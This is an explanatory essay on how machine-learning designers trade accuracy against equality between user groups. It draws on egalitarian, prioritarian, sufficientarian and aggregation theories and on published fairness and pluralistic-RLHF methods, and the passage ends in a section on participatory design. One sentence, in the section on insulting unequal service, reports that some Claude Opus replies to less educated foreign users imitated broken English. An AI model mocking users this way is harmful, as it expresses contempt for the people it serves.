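The philosopher Larry Temkin accepts that a world where only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world where everyone is, but he wouldn't blind anybody, because he thinks equality isn't all that matters. Parfit answered that the objection is that blinding the sighted would not be good in any way, whether or not egalitarians would do it. He later wrote that the objection has considerable force but is not decisive.

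Egalitarians who also value welfare, as Temkin does, need not choose Model 3. They might accept Model 2's 12 extra errors to cut the gap from 20 points to 6, but reject Model 3's further 68 errors to close it completely. They have no formula for making this trade-off, though. Parfit suggests it can be hard to say whether a society where everyone is at a welfare level of 150 is better than one where half are at 200 and half are somewhere between 120 and 150.

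Other egalitarians object only to inequality that involves wrongdoing. They can hold that people who are worse off through no fault of their own have a claim to be raised to the level of others, but not to have others brought down. On this view, there is no reason to move from Model 2 to Model 3.

### How fairness methods level down

Software engineers level down too, often without noticing. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, trace the problem to how standard methods enforce equality. A rule that an app must catch the same share of depressed students in each group doesn't specify what that share should be, so the app could catch all of them, half of them or none. Engineers usually pick the most accurate model that obeys the rule.

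To bring the two groups' detection rates together with the least loss of accuracy, the method changes the predictions the model is least sure about, because many of those are wrong anyway. It therefore flags more borderline students in the group with the lower detection rate and clears more in the other group. Raising the lower rate all the way to the higher one would mean changing predictions the model is more confident about, which would reduce accuracy further.

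Mittelstadt and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary system that misses more future lung cancers in Black patients than in white patients. The invented figures below apply their example to the depression app, with 160 depressed users in A and 100 in B.

| Stage | Caught in A | Caught in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 144 (90%) | 60 (60%) | 30 points |
| Flag more borderline users in B | 144 (90%) | 75 (75%) | 15 points |
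| Clear borderline users in A | 120 (75%) | 75 (75%) | None |

The first change finds 15 more depressed students but also causes some false alarms. The second misses 24 more of them and helps nobody in B. But each change cuts the gap by 15 points, so a team that reports only the gap would count them as equally successful.

To see how often this happens, Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. They enforced three fairness measures in turn with Fairlearn, and each time the measure improved for the group that had been doing worse and fell for the other. A method from the IBM toolkit had the same effect. They acknowledge that these results don't prove levelling down, because one group's loss may have been necessary for the other's gain. They also cite a study of computer vision in which most fairness methods lowered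 the detection rate for every group, which is harder to defend.

### When unequal service is an insult

Unequal service can wrong people by expressing contempt for them, even if it does them little other harm. In 2024, some of Claude Opus's replies to less educated foreign users imitated broken English. Those users could complain about the mockery even when the answer was correct. Part of their complaint is that other users got respect, but mocking everyone would not resolve it.

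Levelling down can even make the insult worse. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe how Jackson, Mississippi, closed all its public swimming pools after being ordered to desegregate them, which the US Supreme Court allowed in 1971. Black and white residents then had equal access because neither group had any public pools, but the city had made it plain that it would rather have no pools than integrated ones. In another case, a student sued after her school kept her out of an honour society because of her pregnancy, marital status and living situation. She won, and the school district withdrew from the programme.

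Withholding a service from everyone can also show support for the people who had been denied it. Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone until the state resolved whether same-sex couples could marry. Gay and lesbian residents took this as support, partly because it was temporary and meant to help them gain the right to marry sooner.

A company might have a similar reason to switch off face login for everyone while it fixes a version that fails people with dark skin. The case for switching off a depression screener is much weaker, because doing so could seriously harm the students whose depression it would have caught. Mittelstadt and colleagues think that taking something from the better-off group is easier to justify when the two groups compete for it. A college may have to cut an expensive men's sports programme to fund women's sports properly, but nobody has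 to miss cancers in men to find them in women.

### The worst-served group

*Maximin* means making the worst position as good as possible. When designers count errors, the same idea is called *minimax*, which means making the highest error rate as low as possible. The highest rate is 30% under Model 1, 20% under Model 2 and 22% under Model 3, so a designer following this rule chooses Model 2.

Rawls's "difference principle", which designers often credit for the idea of putting the worst-served users first, is narrower than that idea. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* quotes his requirement that social and economic inequalities be "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged members of society". Rawls applied it to a society's basic structure, the main institutions that settle people's liberties and opportunities. Scholars disagree about whether that structure includes private companies.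 He also ranked equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity above the principle. By the least advantaged he meant people with the poorest prospects in matters such as income and wealth, who may not be the people for whom an app has the highest error rate.

Maximin allows any loss to the better served for the sake of a tiny gain to the worst served. Suppose the engineers build a fourth model, with errors of 19% in A and 19.5% in B. Compared with Model 2, it spares one person in B a wrong result but gives wrong results to 40 more people in A. The rule would still favour it. Harsanyi made a similar complaint in 1975, arguing that someone who always guarded against the worst outcome would turn down a far better job in another city because the plane there might crash.

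Rawls replied to this kind of objection that his principle was not meant for such abstract possibilities. He thought that in a real society the prospects of different classes tend to rise together, so vast losses for tiny gains are unlikely. That may be true of an economy, but engineers can adjust a model in very small steps, so they can easily produce options like the fourth model.

### Enough for everyone

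The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in "Equality as a Moral Ideal" (1987) that it matters morally whether each person has enough, not whether everyone has the same. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2024) draws on him for an example in which ten people each need five units of medicine to survive, but there are only 40 units. If everyone gets an equal share of four, all ten die, but an unequal division could save eight.

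For the screening app, the choice depends on where the team sets the limit.

| Highest acceptable error rate in any group | Models that pass |
|---|---|
| 15% | None |
| 20% | Model 2 |
| 25% | Models 2 and 3 |
| 30% | All three |

At 30%, sufficiency gives no reason to prefer any of the three models. The team would need a second principle even to rule out Model 3, which is worse than Model 2 for both groups.

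A team could also pick the limit that justifies the model it already wanted. Sometimes the facts prevent this, as when half a pill cures nobody. A screening team could set the limit at the point where the app starts to do a group more harm than good. Mittelstadt and colleagues similarly propose requiring a minimum level of performance for every group instead of equal performance. A hospital might require its system to catch at least a certain share of cancers in each group. Unlike a rule of equal performance, a minimum gives engineers no reason to make the system worse for a group already above it.

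A minimum doesn't settle who should go without when there isn't enough. In the medicine example, somebody still has to choose which two people die.

### Extra weight for the worse off

Parfit called his alternative to equality the *Priority View*, which holds that "benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are". He developed it from an example by Thomas Nagel. A parent has two children, one healthy and one with a painful disability, and can move either to a city where the disabled child could get special treatment or to a suburb where the healthy child would flourish. The healthy child would gain more from the suburb than the disabled child would from the city. Nagel thought helping the disabled child was more urgent, but that this urgency was not always decisive.

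An egalitarian might give the same answer because it would narrow the gap between the children. On the Priority View, the disabled child's claim would be just as strong without a healthier sibling. Parfit compares this to mountaineers, who find it harder to breathe the higher they climb, whether or not anyone is below them. People who hold this view see nothing good in levelling down, because it benefits nobody.

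They would therefore never choose Model 3 over Model 2. They would choose Model 2 over Model 1 if an error in B counted more than 1.6 times as much as one in A, the same threshold as when errors in B do more damage. But here two errors that do equal damage can count differently, because one falls on someone whose life is going worse. So B's high error rate is not enough to give it priority. If B consisted of rich students with a new phone that the developers had not tested, people who hold the Priority View might favour A.

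Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009) objected in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others* that the view treats a risk to one person like a conflict between two. Parfit restates the problem with a man called Tom, who is equally likely to be badly off (level 10) or very well off (level 80). A stranger must choose how to help Tom without knowing which he is, and can't ask him.

| | If Tom is badly off | If Tom is well off | Average |
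|---|---|---|---|
| Help Tom only if he is badly off | 20 | 80 | 50 |
| Help Tom only if he is well off | 10 | 91 | 50.5 |

The second option is slightly better for Tom on average. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think it would be reasonable to choose it, since Tom both faces the risk and stands to gain. If the choice were between two people, one at 10 and one at 80, they would help the person at 10, who gets nothing from the other's gain. But the Priority View supports the first option in both cases. In *Equality versus Priority*, they argue that egalitarian views better respect both the unity of each person's life and the separateness of people.

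Parfit replied with a third case. One of two men, Tom and Ted, is badly off and the other is well off, but nobody knows which. Otsuka agrees that the stranger should help whoever is badly off. Yet Tom's possible gains and their odds are the same as when he was alone. Parfit asks why, if Tom could rightly complain about getting no help in one case, he couldn't do so in the other.

One possible answer is that Tom's complaint in the third case is partly about Ted, who gained while Tom did not. Parfit considered this and thought the complaint would be the same either way. Otsuka and Voorhoeve also limit their claim to cases where the stranger sets aside how Tom compares with the rest of the world. *In Defence of the Priority View* (Porter, 2012) argues that their case is weaker than it looks. *In defense of priority (and equality)* argues that the Priority View survives the objection but must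 give up some of its opposition to egalitarianism.

The dispute matters most for settings that affect only one user. A student might reasonably prefer a version of the app that works better on average but worse in a bad term, and the Priority View could count against giving them that version. The dispute matters much less when a team picks one model for 1,000 people, because some users will lose so that others can gain.

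### Many small losses against a few large ones

Moving from Model 1 to Model 2 lowers each B user's risk of a wrong result by 10 percentage points and raises each A user's risk by 4. A designer who adds up these changes would choose Model 1, because A has four times as many users. Comparing users one at a time instead favors Model 2, since each B user gains more than any A user loses.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon defended the one-at-a-time method in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). In his example, a technician, Jones, is trapped in a television transmitter room and getting painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones however many people are watching, because no viewer has a complaint remotely as serious as his.

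John Taurek had gone further in "Should the Numbers Count?" (1977). In his example, one person needs a whole supply of a drug to survive, while five others need only a fifth of it each. Taurek would toss a coin to decide whom to save, since nobody suffers more than one death. Scanlon disagreed about cases like this, where the individual claims are equally strong. He argued that if one life is at stake on each side and a second person joins one side, ignoring that person treats their life as if it made no difference.

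In "How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?" (2014), Alex Voorhoeve took the middle position that claims can be added together, but only if each is strong enough to be relevant beside the strongest competing claim. A viewer's annoyance isn't relevant beside Jones's pain, but a 4-point risk probably is relevant beside a 10-point risk of the same harm. Voorhoeve's approach would therefore probably favour Model 1, while comparing users one at a time would favour Model 2.

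However, an added risk of 4 points is a small loss only before anyone gets a result. Afterwards, 32 more people in A have a wrong result, and each is as badly off as any of the 20 people whom Model 2 spares in B. Suppose A had 800,000 users and each faced an extra risk of 0.1 points. That risk would look trivial beside a 10-point risk, yet 800 more people in A would get a wrong result to spare 20 in B. The designer's inability to name those 800 people in advance is not a good reason to dismiss them.

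If improving the app for B meant only that everyone in A had to spend 30 more seconds on a questionnaire, each person's loss would stay small, and it would be much more plausible that no number of such losses could outweigh a missed case of severe depression.

### Lotteries and turns

Parfit notes that when people have equal claims to something that can't be divided, fairness may require a lottery with equal chances. For example, a campus clinic with one appointment left could fairly draw lots between two equally ill students who want it, but if one is much sicker, that student should have it.

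A lottery is usually a poor way to choose a model. In the app that measures only movement, the rule that suits one group is wrong about 20% of that group and 80% of the other. Drawing a rule at random for each user would give everyone the same chance of an error, but that chance would be 50%, no better than guessing. Drawing one rule for the whole app would give each group an equal chance of getting the rule that suits it, but the other group would have an 80% error rate.

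Taking turns can work better because nobody has to use a useless model. A team that can make one improvement a term might first help students who work at night, then students without a counsellor. This is fair if the two groups' claims are about equally strong, waiting does little harm and the second group actually gets its turn. Taking turns does little for a student who drops out in the first term because the app missed their depression.

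### Choosing without knowing your place

Harsanyi and Rawls both asked what people would choose if they did not know who they would be, a condition Rawls called the *veil of ignorance*. Harsanyi assumed that choosers had an equal chance of being each person, and concluded that they would maximise average welfare. Rawls assumed that they did not know the odds, and argued that people choosing the basic terms of their whole lives would protect themselves against the worst position.

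For the screening app, the answer can depend on what the chooser knows. A chooser who knows the group sizes would calculate a lower risk of error under Model 1 (14.0% against 15.2%). Without the sizes, the chooser might guard against the worst case and pick Model 2. Treating A and B as equally likely would also favor Model 2, because its two error rates average 17%, against 20% for Model 1. Parfit thought Harsanyi's version could do little to support utilitarianism, because utilitarianism is roughly self-interest plus impartiality and Harsanyi had already assumed both. Rawls's version has a similar problem, because hiding the odds makes caution look more sensible.

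In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested what people choose. They recruited 2,508 people for five online studies and analysed the answers of the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. Participants did a tree-harvesting task with an AI assistant and three other players, who were bots. The four players' fields ranged from sparse to dense, and participants expected a bigger bonus for a bigger harvest.

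Each participant chose whether the assistant should help the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible by working in the denser fields. Some chose before learning which field they would get, and others chose afterwards. Weidinger and colleagues call the option of helping the most disadvantaged "prioritarian", but it aimed to maximize the lowest harvest, so it is closer to maximin than to Parfit's view.

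The table shows how much the veil raised the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged. For example, with an odds ratio of 2.6, if 50% of people chose to help the disadvantaged without the veil, 72% would do so with it.

| Study | Participants recruited | Version | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Written description of the task | 9.3 |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat of study 1 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 891 | Playable game | 2.2 |
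| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 |
| 5 | 235 | Options labelled only "Principle A" and "Principle B" | No significant effect |

The researchers then gave each participant a new field at random and asked them to choose again. In study 2, some people who had chosen to help the disadvantaged would now earn more under the other rule. Of these, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. Among people who had chosen the largest harvest, when that choice no longer suited them, only 29% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept it, compared with 33% of the others.

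Rawls's critics often suspect that people behind the veil are just insuring themselves. To check, Weidinger and colleagues asked participants why they had chosen as they did and measured their attitudes to risk. In study 1, whether people mentioned fairness accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%. But participants explained themselves after choosing, so some may have used fairness to justify a choice they had made for other reasons. Oddly, the veil also still had an effect in study 4, where participants had only bots to be fair to.

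Study 5 suggests that wording matters, because the veil had no clear effect when participants saw only charts of the results, without the phrase "most disadvantaged". Participants also chose between just two options, for small rewards, and each field had one player. Nobody had to decide whether to put 200 people ahead of 800, so the results are weak evidence for choosing Model 2 over Model 1.

### Can a group be the worst off?

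Only the individual members of a group can suffer a wrong result. B's error rate of 30% under Model 1 means that 60 of its 200 members get one. Rawls explained his difference principle through the average prospects of social classes, but Hertweck and colleagues point out that most theories of distributive justice since then have been about individuals.

A rule based on group averages can help the wrong people. Suppose everyone needs a welfare level of at least 50. In one group, 95% of people are at 51 and 5% are at 10, so the average is about 49. In another, 95% are at 49 and 5% are at 90, so the average is about 51. A designer who required each group's average to reach 50 would help the first group, where nearly everyone has enough, and ignore the second, where hardly anyone does. Hertweck and colleagues use an example like this to argue against simply replacing "individual" with "group"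 in a moral principle. Maximin has a similar weakness when applied to group averages. A designer who improves only the group with the lowest average will miss the very worst-off people if they belong to a group that does well on average.

Looking only at individuals can also miss inequality between groups. If six people earn hourly wages of €10, €20, €30, €40, €50 and €60, and three of them are from a marginalised group, the lowest wage is €10 whether that group holds the three lowest-paid jobs or is spread across the scale. The two cases are therefore equal under maximin. Hertweck and colleagues think people who care about the worst off should still object if the marginalised group has all the worst jobs and its members are just as able and motivated as everyone else.

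They therefore ask separately how far the results depart from the ideal distribution among individuals and whether those departures fall unfairly on particular groups. For maximin, they suggest checking whether members of each group are about equally likely to be among the worst-off 5% of people. They acknowledge that levelling down could again produce equality on this second check, and discuss a minimum standard for each group as an alternative.

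Ideally, the screening app would give everyone a correct result. Model 1 comes closest to this ideal but spreads its errors least evenly, while Model 3 spreads its errors evenly but is furthest from the ideal. Hertweck and colleagues regard how to balance closeness to the ideal against an even spread of errors as a moral question.

B's claim in this choice comes from its members. If a designer knows only that a student is in B, the group's 30% error rate is the best estimate of that student's risk, and the student can object to that risk. If the designer then learns that most errors fall on students who work at night, whichever group they belong to, those students have the stronger claim.

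## How is a priority built into a model, and how strong should it be?

Engineers usually build a priority into a model by weighting some errors more heavily than others. They can fix the weight in advance or let the training process adjust it. For the depression screening app, the weight doesn't have to be exact, because any weight above 1.6 on errors in group B produces the same model.

### Fixed weights

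Model 2 is better than Model 1 at any weight above 1.6, because switching to it adds 32 errors in A and removes 20 in B. Model 3 is worse than Model 2 at any weight, because it makes more errors in both groups. Colleagues who disagree about whether the weight should be 2 or 5 can therefore still agree on Model 2.

A team can also set a weight by accident. If it judges models by the plain average of the two groups' error rates, it gives each error in B four times the weight of an error in A, because A has four times as many users.

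A weight used in training may not have the intended effect on the finished model. In the study by Tobin and colleagues, too much weight on disordered speech made the model worse for people with mild speech disorders. It is safer to train several models with different weights, measure each group's errors on new data, and use the moral weight only to choose among the models.

### One number for aversion to inequality

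A fixed weight stays the same however far behind a group is. In 1970 the economist Anthony Atkinson proposed a formula in which gains count for more the worse off their recipients are, much as in Parfit's Priority View. A single number, *ε*, sets how much more. If a group's welfare *w* is one minus its error rate, the formula gives the screening app a score of

(0.8 × w_A^(1−ε) + 0.2 × w_B^(1−ε))^(1/(1−ε)).

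The score is the level of welfare that would be just as good as the actual, unequal levels if everyone had it. When *ε* is 0, it is the ordinary average. (When *ε* is exactly 1, the formula needs a slightly different form.)

| ε | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.860 | 0.848 | 0.780 | Model 1 |
| 2 | 0.851 | 0.847 | 0.780 | Model 1 |
| 3 | 0.846 | 0.847 | 0.780 | Model 2 |
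| 10 | 0.805 | 0.844 | 0.780 | Model 2 |

Models 1 and 2 tie when A's loss from the move equals B's gain:

0.8 × (0.86^(1−ε) − 0.90^(1−ε)) = 0.2 × (0.70^(1−ε) − 0.80^(1−ε)).

At *ε* = 2.9, both sides are about 0.088. The first errors removed from B count about 2.1 times as much as errors in A, and the last only 1.2 times, because B has nearly caught up with A. The weight averages 1.6 over the whole move, as before.

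The figure of 2.9 depends on how the team measures welfare. If welfare were two minus the error rate, perhaps because the rest of a student's life matters too, the switch would come at about 6.5. The calculation also gives each person their group's average. If the team instead scored each person 1 for a correct result and 0 for a wrong one, Model 1 would score higher at any *ε* below 1, and at higher values the formula would require dividing by zero.

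### Letting training set the weights

Under the minimax rule, designers don't have to choose a weight. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, train such a model through a repeated game between a "learner" and a "regulator". In each round, the learner fits the model with the lowest weighted error. The regulator then multiplies each group's weight by

e^(η × the group's error rate),

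where *η* sets the size of the step, so the group with the most errors gains weight fastest. The table below plays this game with the app's three models, with *η* = 1 and the weights rescaled to add up to 1.

| Round | Weight on A | Weight on B | Model the learner picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | Model 1 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.23 | Model 1 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.27 | Model 1 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.31 | Model 2 |
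| 5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | Model 2 |

The learner switches once B's weight passes 29%, just as average-error training would switch once B's share of users passed 29%. For each prediction, the final system uses the model from a randomly chosen round. After 100 rounds, it would use Model 1 for 3% of predictions, so B's error rate would be 20.3%, close to the minimum of 20%. For *K* groups, Diana and colleagues prove that ln(K) / (2d²) rounds are enough to bring the highest group error rate within *d* of the lowest possible value. With two groups and a margin of one percentage point, that is about 3,500 rounds.

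They also show that a model with equal errors is never better for any group than a minimax model from the same set of options. Under Model 3, for example, every group has an error rate of 22%. The minimax model is the option with the lowest maximum error rate across groups, so no group can have an error rate above 22% under it.

The difference can be large. On the COMPAS data about criminal defendants, Diana and colleagues protected groups defined by both race and sex. Group error rates ranged from about 29.5% to 32.5% under the minimax model, but were 38% or 39% for every group under the equal-error model. These are errors on the training data, so they don't show how either method would treat new defendants. On data about bike rentals in Seoul, grouped by season, switching from minimax to equal errors only made predictions worse for autumn and winter.

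A second version of the game limits every group's error rate and minimises total errors within that limit, which puts the sufficiency principle into practice. With a limit of 25%, the screening app would use Model 1 half the time and Model 2 the other half, giving error rates of 12% in group A and 25% in group B. The limit can also apply to just one kind of error, such as false positives. When the researchers minimised overall error on the COMPAS data, the highest false positive rate in any group was about 37%. Limiting that rate to 5% brought the overall error rate to 39%, and limiting it to zero brought the overall error rate to 44%. A model can always reach a false positive rate of zero by predicting that nobody will reoffend.

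These guarantees are weakest for small groups. On the bike data, with about 2,000 hourly records per season, errors on new data almost matched training errors. We can't expect such a close match for the 22 people in the oldest age group of a depression study.

### The groups above the worst

Minimax ranks two models equally if the worst-served group does equally well under both, even if another group does much better under one. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) extends the rule to the other groups. It first minimizes the highest group error, then picks the models with the lowest second-highest error from those that remain, then the lowest third-highest, and so on.

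A tiny mistake about the worst-served group can change what happens to everyone else. The example below follows theirs, with specific numbers filled in.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Second model | 52% | 0% | 50% |
| Each model half the time | 51% | 25% | 25% |

The exact rule picks the first model, because no other option keeps the highest error to 50%. But if the team wrongly estimates that 51% is the best it can do, the rule picks the half-and-half mix, and group 3's error rises from 0% to 25%. Diana and colleagues propose a definition that allows for such mistakes. The example also casts doubt on the strict ranking, under which a one-point gain for group 1 outweighs any change for the others.

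### When a network memorises its data

*Group distributionally robust optimisation* applies the minimax idea to neural networks by giving more weight to the group with the highest loss. In "Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts" (2019), Sagawa and colleagues found that this method can fail when a network is large enough to memorise its training data. Every group's training error then falls to almost zero, so changing the weights has little effect, but the network may still make many mistakes on new members of a small group.

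Stopping training early, or penalising extreme parameter values, made it harder for the network to memorise its training data. Combined with the group weights, this raised accuracy for the worst-served group by 10 to 40 percentage points across three tasks, while average accuracy stayed high. Teams using this method must hold back data from each group to check for overfitting, which leaves less training data for groups that already have little.

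### Comparing options by their results

Minimising error rates is a poor way to set a priority if the same error harms some people more than others. In *First-See-Then-Design*, Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026) instead plot each possible policy by its value to the decision-maker, such as a bank's profit, and by how it distributes benefits among the people it affects. They measure that distribution by the gap between groups' average benefits and by the average benefit of the worst-off group. The people choosing a policy can then see the options before committing to a fairness rule.

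The choice of measure mattered a great deal in a German dataset of loan applicants. With separate rules for each group, a bank could serve the worst-off group well and keep about 98% of its maximum profit. Closing the gap between groups completely would have cut that to less than 75%. Policies that made the best trade-offs between accuracy and equal approval rates for creditworthy applicants often did poorly when judged by profit and benefits.

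Gupta and colleagues also tested randomised policies, which give applicants near the cut-off some chance of a loan. Randomising can fill gaps in the trade-off frontier. Suppose the screening app's only compromise between Models 1 and 2 had errors of 13% in A and 25% in B. No priority weight would make it the best choice, because choosing between Models 1 and 2 by coin toss would give errors of 12% and 25%.

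The table shows how each kind of policy scored on new data when all groups had the same rule, on a scale from 0 (the worst outcome) to 1 (the ideal outcome).

| Dataset | Gap between groups: fixed cut-off | Gap between groups: randomised | Worst-off group: fixed cut-off | Worst-off group: randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit (simulated) | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Hiring (simulated) | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
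| German loans | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Home Credit loans | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Hospital sepsis care | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

Randomising gave many more ways to narrow the gap in three datasets, but made almost no difference in the other two. It hardly helped the worst-off group in any of the five, so a team following maximin would have little reason to let chance decide between two equally qualified applicants. The researchers made up the values of outcomes such as a repaid loan or a wrongful refusal, and say people may dispute them in practice.

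### Adding fairness to accuracy

A team may want to combine several measures of accuracy and fairness in one score. Kinney (2025), in *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms*, argues that the score should be a weighted sum:

overall value = constant + Σ (weight of each measure × value of its result).

The argument adapts a 1955 theorem by Harsanyi to an imaginary team of advisers, each of whom cares about only one measure. Kinney thinks the team should be indifferent between two gambles if every adviser is. Given that condition, the theorem shows that the overall value must be a weighted sum.

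Critics of this kind of principle object that two gambles can look equally good to everyone beforehand even though only one risks leaving someone very badly off. Kinney accepts that the objection is serious when the advisers are real people, but thinks it has no force when they only represent measures. The argument therefore doesn't show that a designer should add up users' welfare.

The team must also decide how to turn each measure into a value, which can matter as much as the weights. Kinney scored COMPAS on two measures of accuracy and one of fairness. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS wrongly predicted reoffending for about 44% of Black defendants and 29% of others, a gap of 0.145. Kinney first set the value of each measure at one divided by its shortfall. This gave fairness a value of 6.90 and the accuracy measures 2.18 and 1.35, so COMPAS scored highest for someone who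 cared only about fairness, even though it is notorious for being unfair. Kinney then took the logarithm of the fairness value, which cut it to 1.93, and COMPAS scored highest for someone who cared only about the first accuracy measure.

Weighting a gap is also quite different from weighting a group's errors. Suppose a team scores the screening app as

percentage of correct results − w × gap in percentage points.

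Model 1 scores 86 − 20w, Model 2 scores 84.8 − 6w, and Model 3 scores 78. Model 2 scores highest when *w* is between about 0.09 and 1.13. Above that, Model 3 scores highest, although it is worse for both groups. A high weight on the gap can therefore cause levelling down, which no weight on B's errors can do. In *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, Baumann (2025) likewise identifies cases in which rules meant to improve fairness leave some subgroups significantly worse off.

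### Language models and conflicting preferences

Developers of chat assistants face a similar choice when people disagree about what makes a good answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns to predict which they will prefer. The assistant then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. A single reward model blends everyone's preferences, so its scores usually favor the answers that the larger group prefers.

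In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 play two groups of users who wanted different kinds of answers. The table shows how often a single reward model correctly predicted each group's choices.

| Majority to minority | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

When the majority was only twice as large, the reward model was already no better than guessing for the minority.

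Their alternative sorts users into groups by their choices and trains a reward model for each group. In each round, it then trains the assistant to please whichever group is doing worst. They tested this on three pairs of groups and used GPT-4 to judge how often the new assistant's answers beat the original's. For the second group in each pair, the new assistant won 56% to 60% of the time. An assistant trained with ordinary RLHF won 45% or 46% of the time when that group was outnumbered ten to one.

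Much of that improvement may come from balanced data, because the new method seems to have learned from equal numbers of users in each group. Ordinary RLHF trained on equal numbers from each group won 52% to 54% of the time for the same groups. The test used only 50 prompts, so the typical sampling error is about 7 percentage points and the remaining difference could be due to chance.

A model can also satisfy some preferences that seem to conflict. In a smaller experiment, 80% of the simulated users wanted film reviews to be positive and 20% wanted them to be short. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews that were too long, while the maximin method produced reviews that were both positive and short.

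In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) train the assistant directly on people's choices, without a reward model. They add the user's group to each prompt, so the assistant can answer groups differently, and shift weight towards the group with the highest loss. This improved results for the worst-performing groups on data about opinions around the world. They acknowledge that focusing on the worst case may lower average performance, so they also offer a version that balances worst-group and average performance. Someone must again choose how much weight to give each.

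A group may have the highest loss only because it is the hardest to please. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) point out in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that putting such a group first can give other groups much worse answers than necessary. For each group, their method divides the welfare the group would get from its own best mix of answers by the welfare it actually gets. A ratio of 1 means the group does as well as it would under that mix.

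They tested the method on ratings that 3,369 people gave to four coffees, and on ratings that Claude Haiku 4.5, playing 16 different characters, gave to six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" The table shows the average ratio for the worst-served group.

| Method | Coffee | Sky answers |
|---|---|---|
| New method, using group membership | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Same method, ignoring groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
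| An existing method that serves everyone alike | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Picking at random | 1.12 | 1.74 |

A ratio of 1.28 means the worst-served group got about 78% of the welfare it could have had, while 1.08 means about 93%. Picking a coffee based on what drinkers liked overall served the worst-off group less well than picking one at random. These were exploratory tests with a few fixed options, and the researchers chose the coffee groups partly by looking at a sample of the data. They did not train a language model this way.

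Comparisons also show which answer someone prefers but not how much it matters to them. A user who slightly prefers short answers may make the same choice as one who can't follow long ones. Brodkey and colleagues prove that this limits what any method can guarantee from one comparison per person. Suppose people choose an option they rate at the top of the scale over one at the bottom 98% of the time. Even with unlimited data, the most any method can guarantee each group is about 48% of the welfare it would get from its best mix. In the coffee test at that level of consistency, the worst-served group got about 91%.

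How developers clean up the data also affects whose preferences count. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) compares five ways of handling disagreement between people who rated answers for toxicity. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 points on the study's scale, compared with 0.229 for average ratings, 0.158 for majority vote, and 0.039 for only the answers on which everyone agreed. Some of the difference may be due to the amount of data, since requiring full agreement means discarding ratings. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that even training that takes account of diverse preferences can reduce several acceptable answers to one.

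### What a team still has to supply

All these methods need somebody to decide what counts as success, and for whom. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) asks developers of language models to state whose judgments define success, such as those of a whole population, a country or a smaller group.

Changing the groups can reverse the result. Suppose 100 of the screening app's 1,000 users work at night. Model 1 is wrong about 50 of them and Model 2 about 60. Among the other 900 users, Model 1 is wrong about 90 and Model 2 about 92. The totals are still 140 and 152. But if the team applies minimax to night workers and everyone else, instead of to A and B, it will prefer Model 1 to Model 2. Even a method that sorts users by their choices needs someone to decide how many groups to look for.

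Changing the measure can have the same effect. In an earlier example, Model 2 made fewer errors in B than Model 1 but missed more depressed students there. A team that wanted to minimise missed cases in B would therefore keep Model 1.

The strength of the priority should depend on the reason for it. If an error in B does twice as much harm, that supports a weight of 2. If people in B are also worse off to begin with, a team that accepts the Priority View could use a higher weight, but it should not count the same disadvantage twice. Minimax does not avoid this judgment, because it sets no limit on the weight while B remains the worse served. A team that finds this too extreme should set a limit, and could ask users what it should be.

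## How can designers and users bring the choice into the open?

Designers can bring the choice into the open by asking people what matters to them before building a model, showing them the options, and recording who chose what and why. Researchers have tried methods for most of these steps, but only one of the five studies below changed a tool people were already using.

### From trade unions to software teams

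In *participatory design*, the people affected by a design share in the decisions about it. The practice began in Scandinavia in the 1970s, when computers were arriving in factories and offices and many workers feared losing their jobs or control of their work. In 1970, the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union decided to study the new technology for itself, and worked with the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard. According to a history from the Stanford Computer Science Department, the project led to training for workers and agreements about technology. Bauhaus Dessau, a German design foundation, lists similar projects in Sweden (DEMOS, 1975–79) and Denmark (DUE, 1977–80). Under DEMOS, a worker had the "right and duty to participate in decisions" about which systems to develop and how to design them.

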